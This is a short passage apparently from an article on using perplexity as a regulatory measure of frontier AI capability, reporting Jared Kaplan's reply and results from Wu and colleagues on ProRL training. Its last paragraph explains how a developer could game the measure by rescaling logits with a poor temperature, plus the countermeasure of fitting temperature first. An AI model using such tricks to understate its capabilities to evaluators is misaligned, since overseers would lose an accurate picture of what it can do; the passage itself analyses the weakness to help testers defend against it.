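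Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Results from Wu and colleagues support Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning. ProRL training made a model better at mathematics but worse at predicting most of the solutions other models had written, so it would have looked less capable if judged by its perplexity on those texts. A company close to the limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining and keep adding abilities through reinforcement learning.

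Someone could game the measure simply by dividing all the logits by a badly chosen temperature. This worsens perplexity but leaves the most likely token unchanged, so the model's answers at temperature 0 stay the same. Testers could prevent this by fitting the best temperature before they measure. Testing the base model instead would avoid the distortions of later training, but would miss the abilities that reinforcement learning adds.
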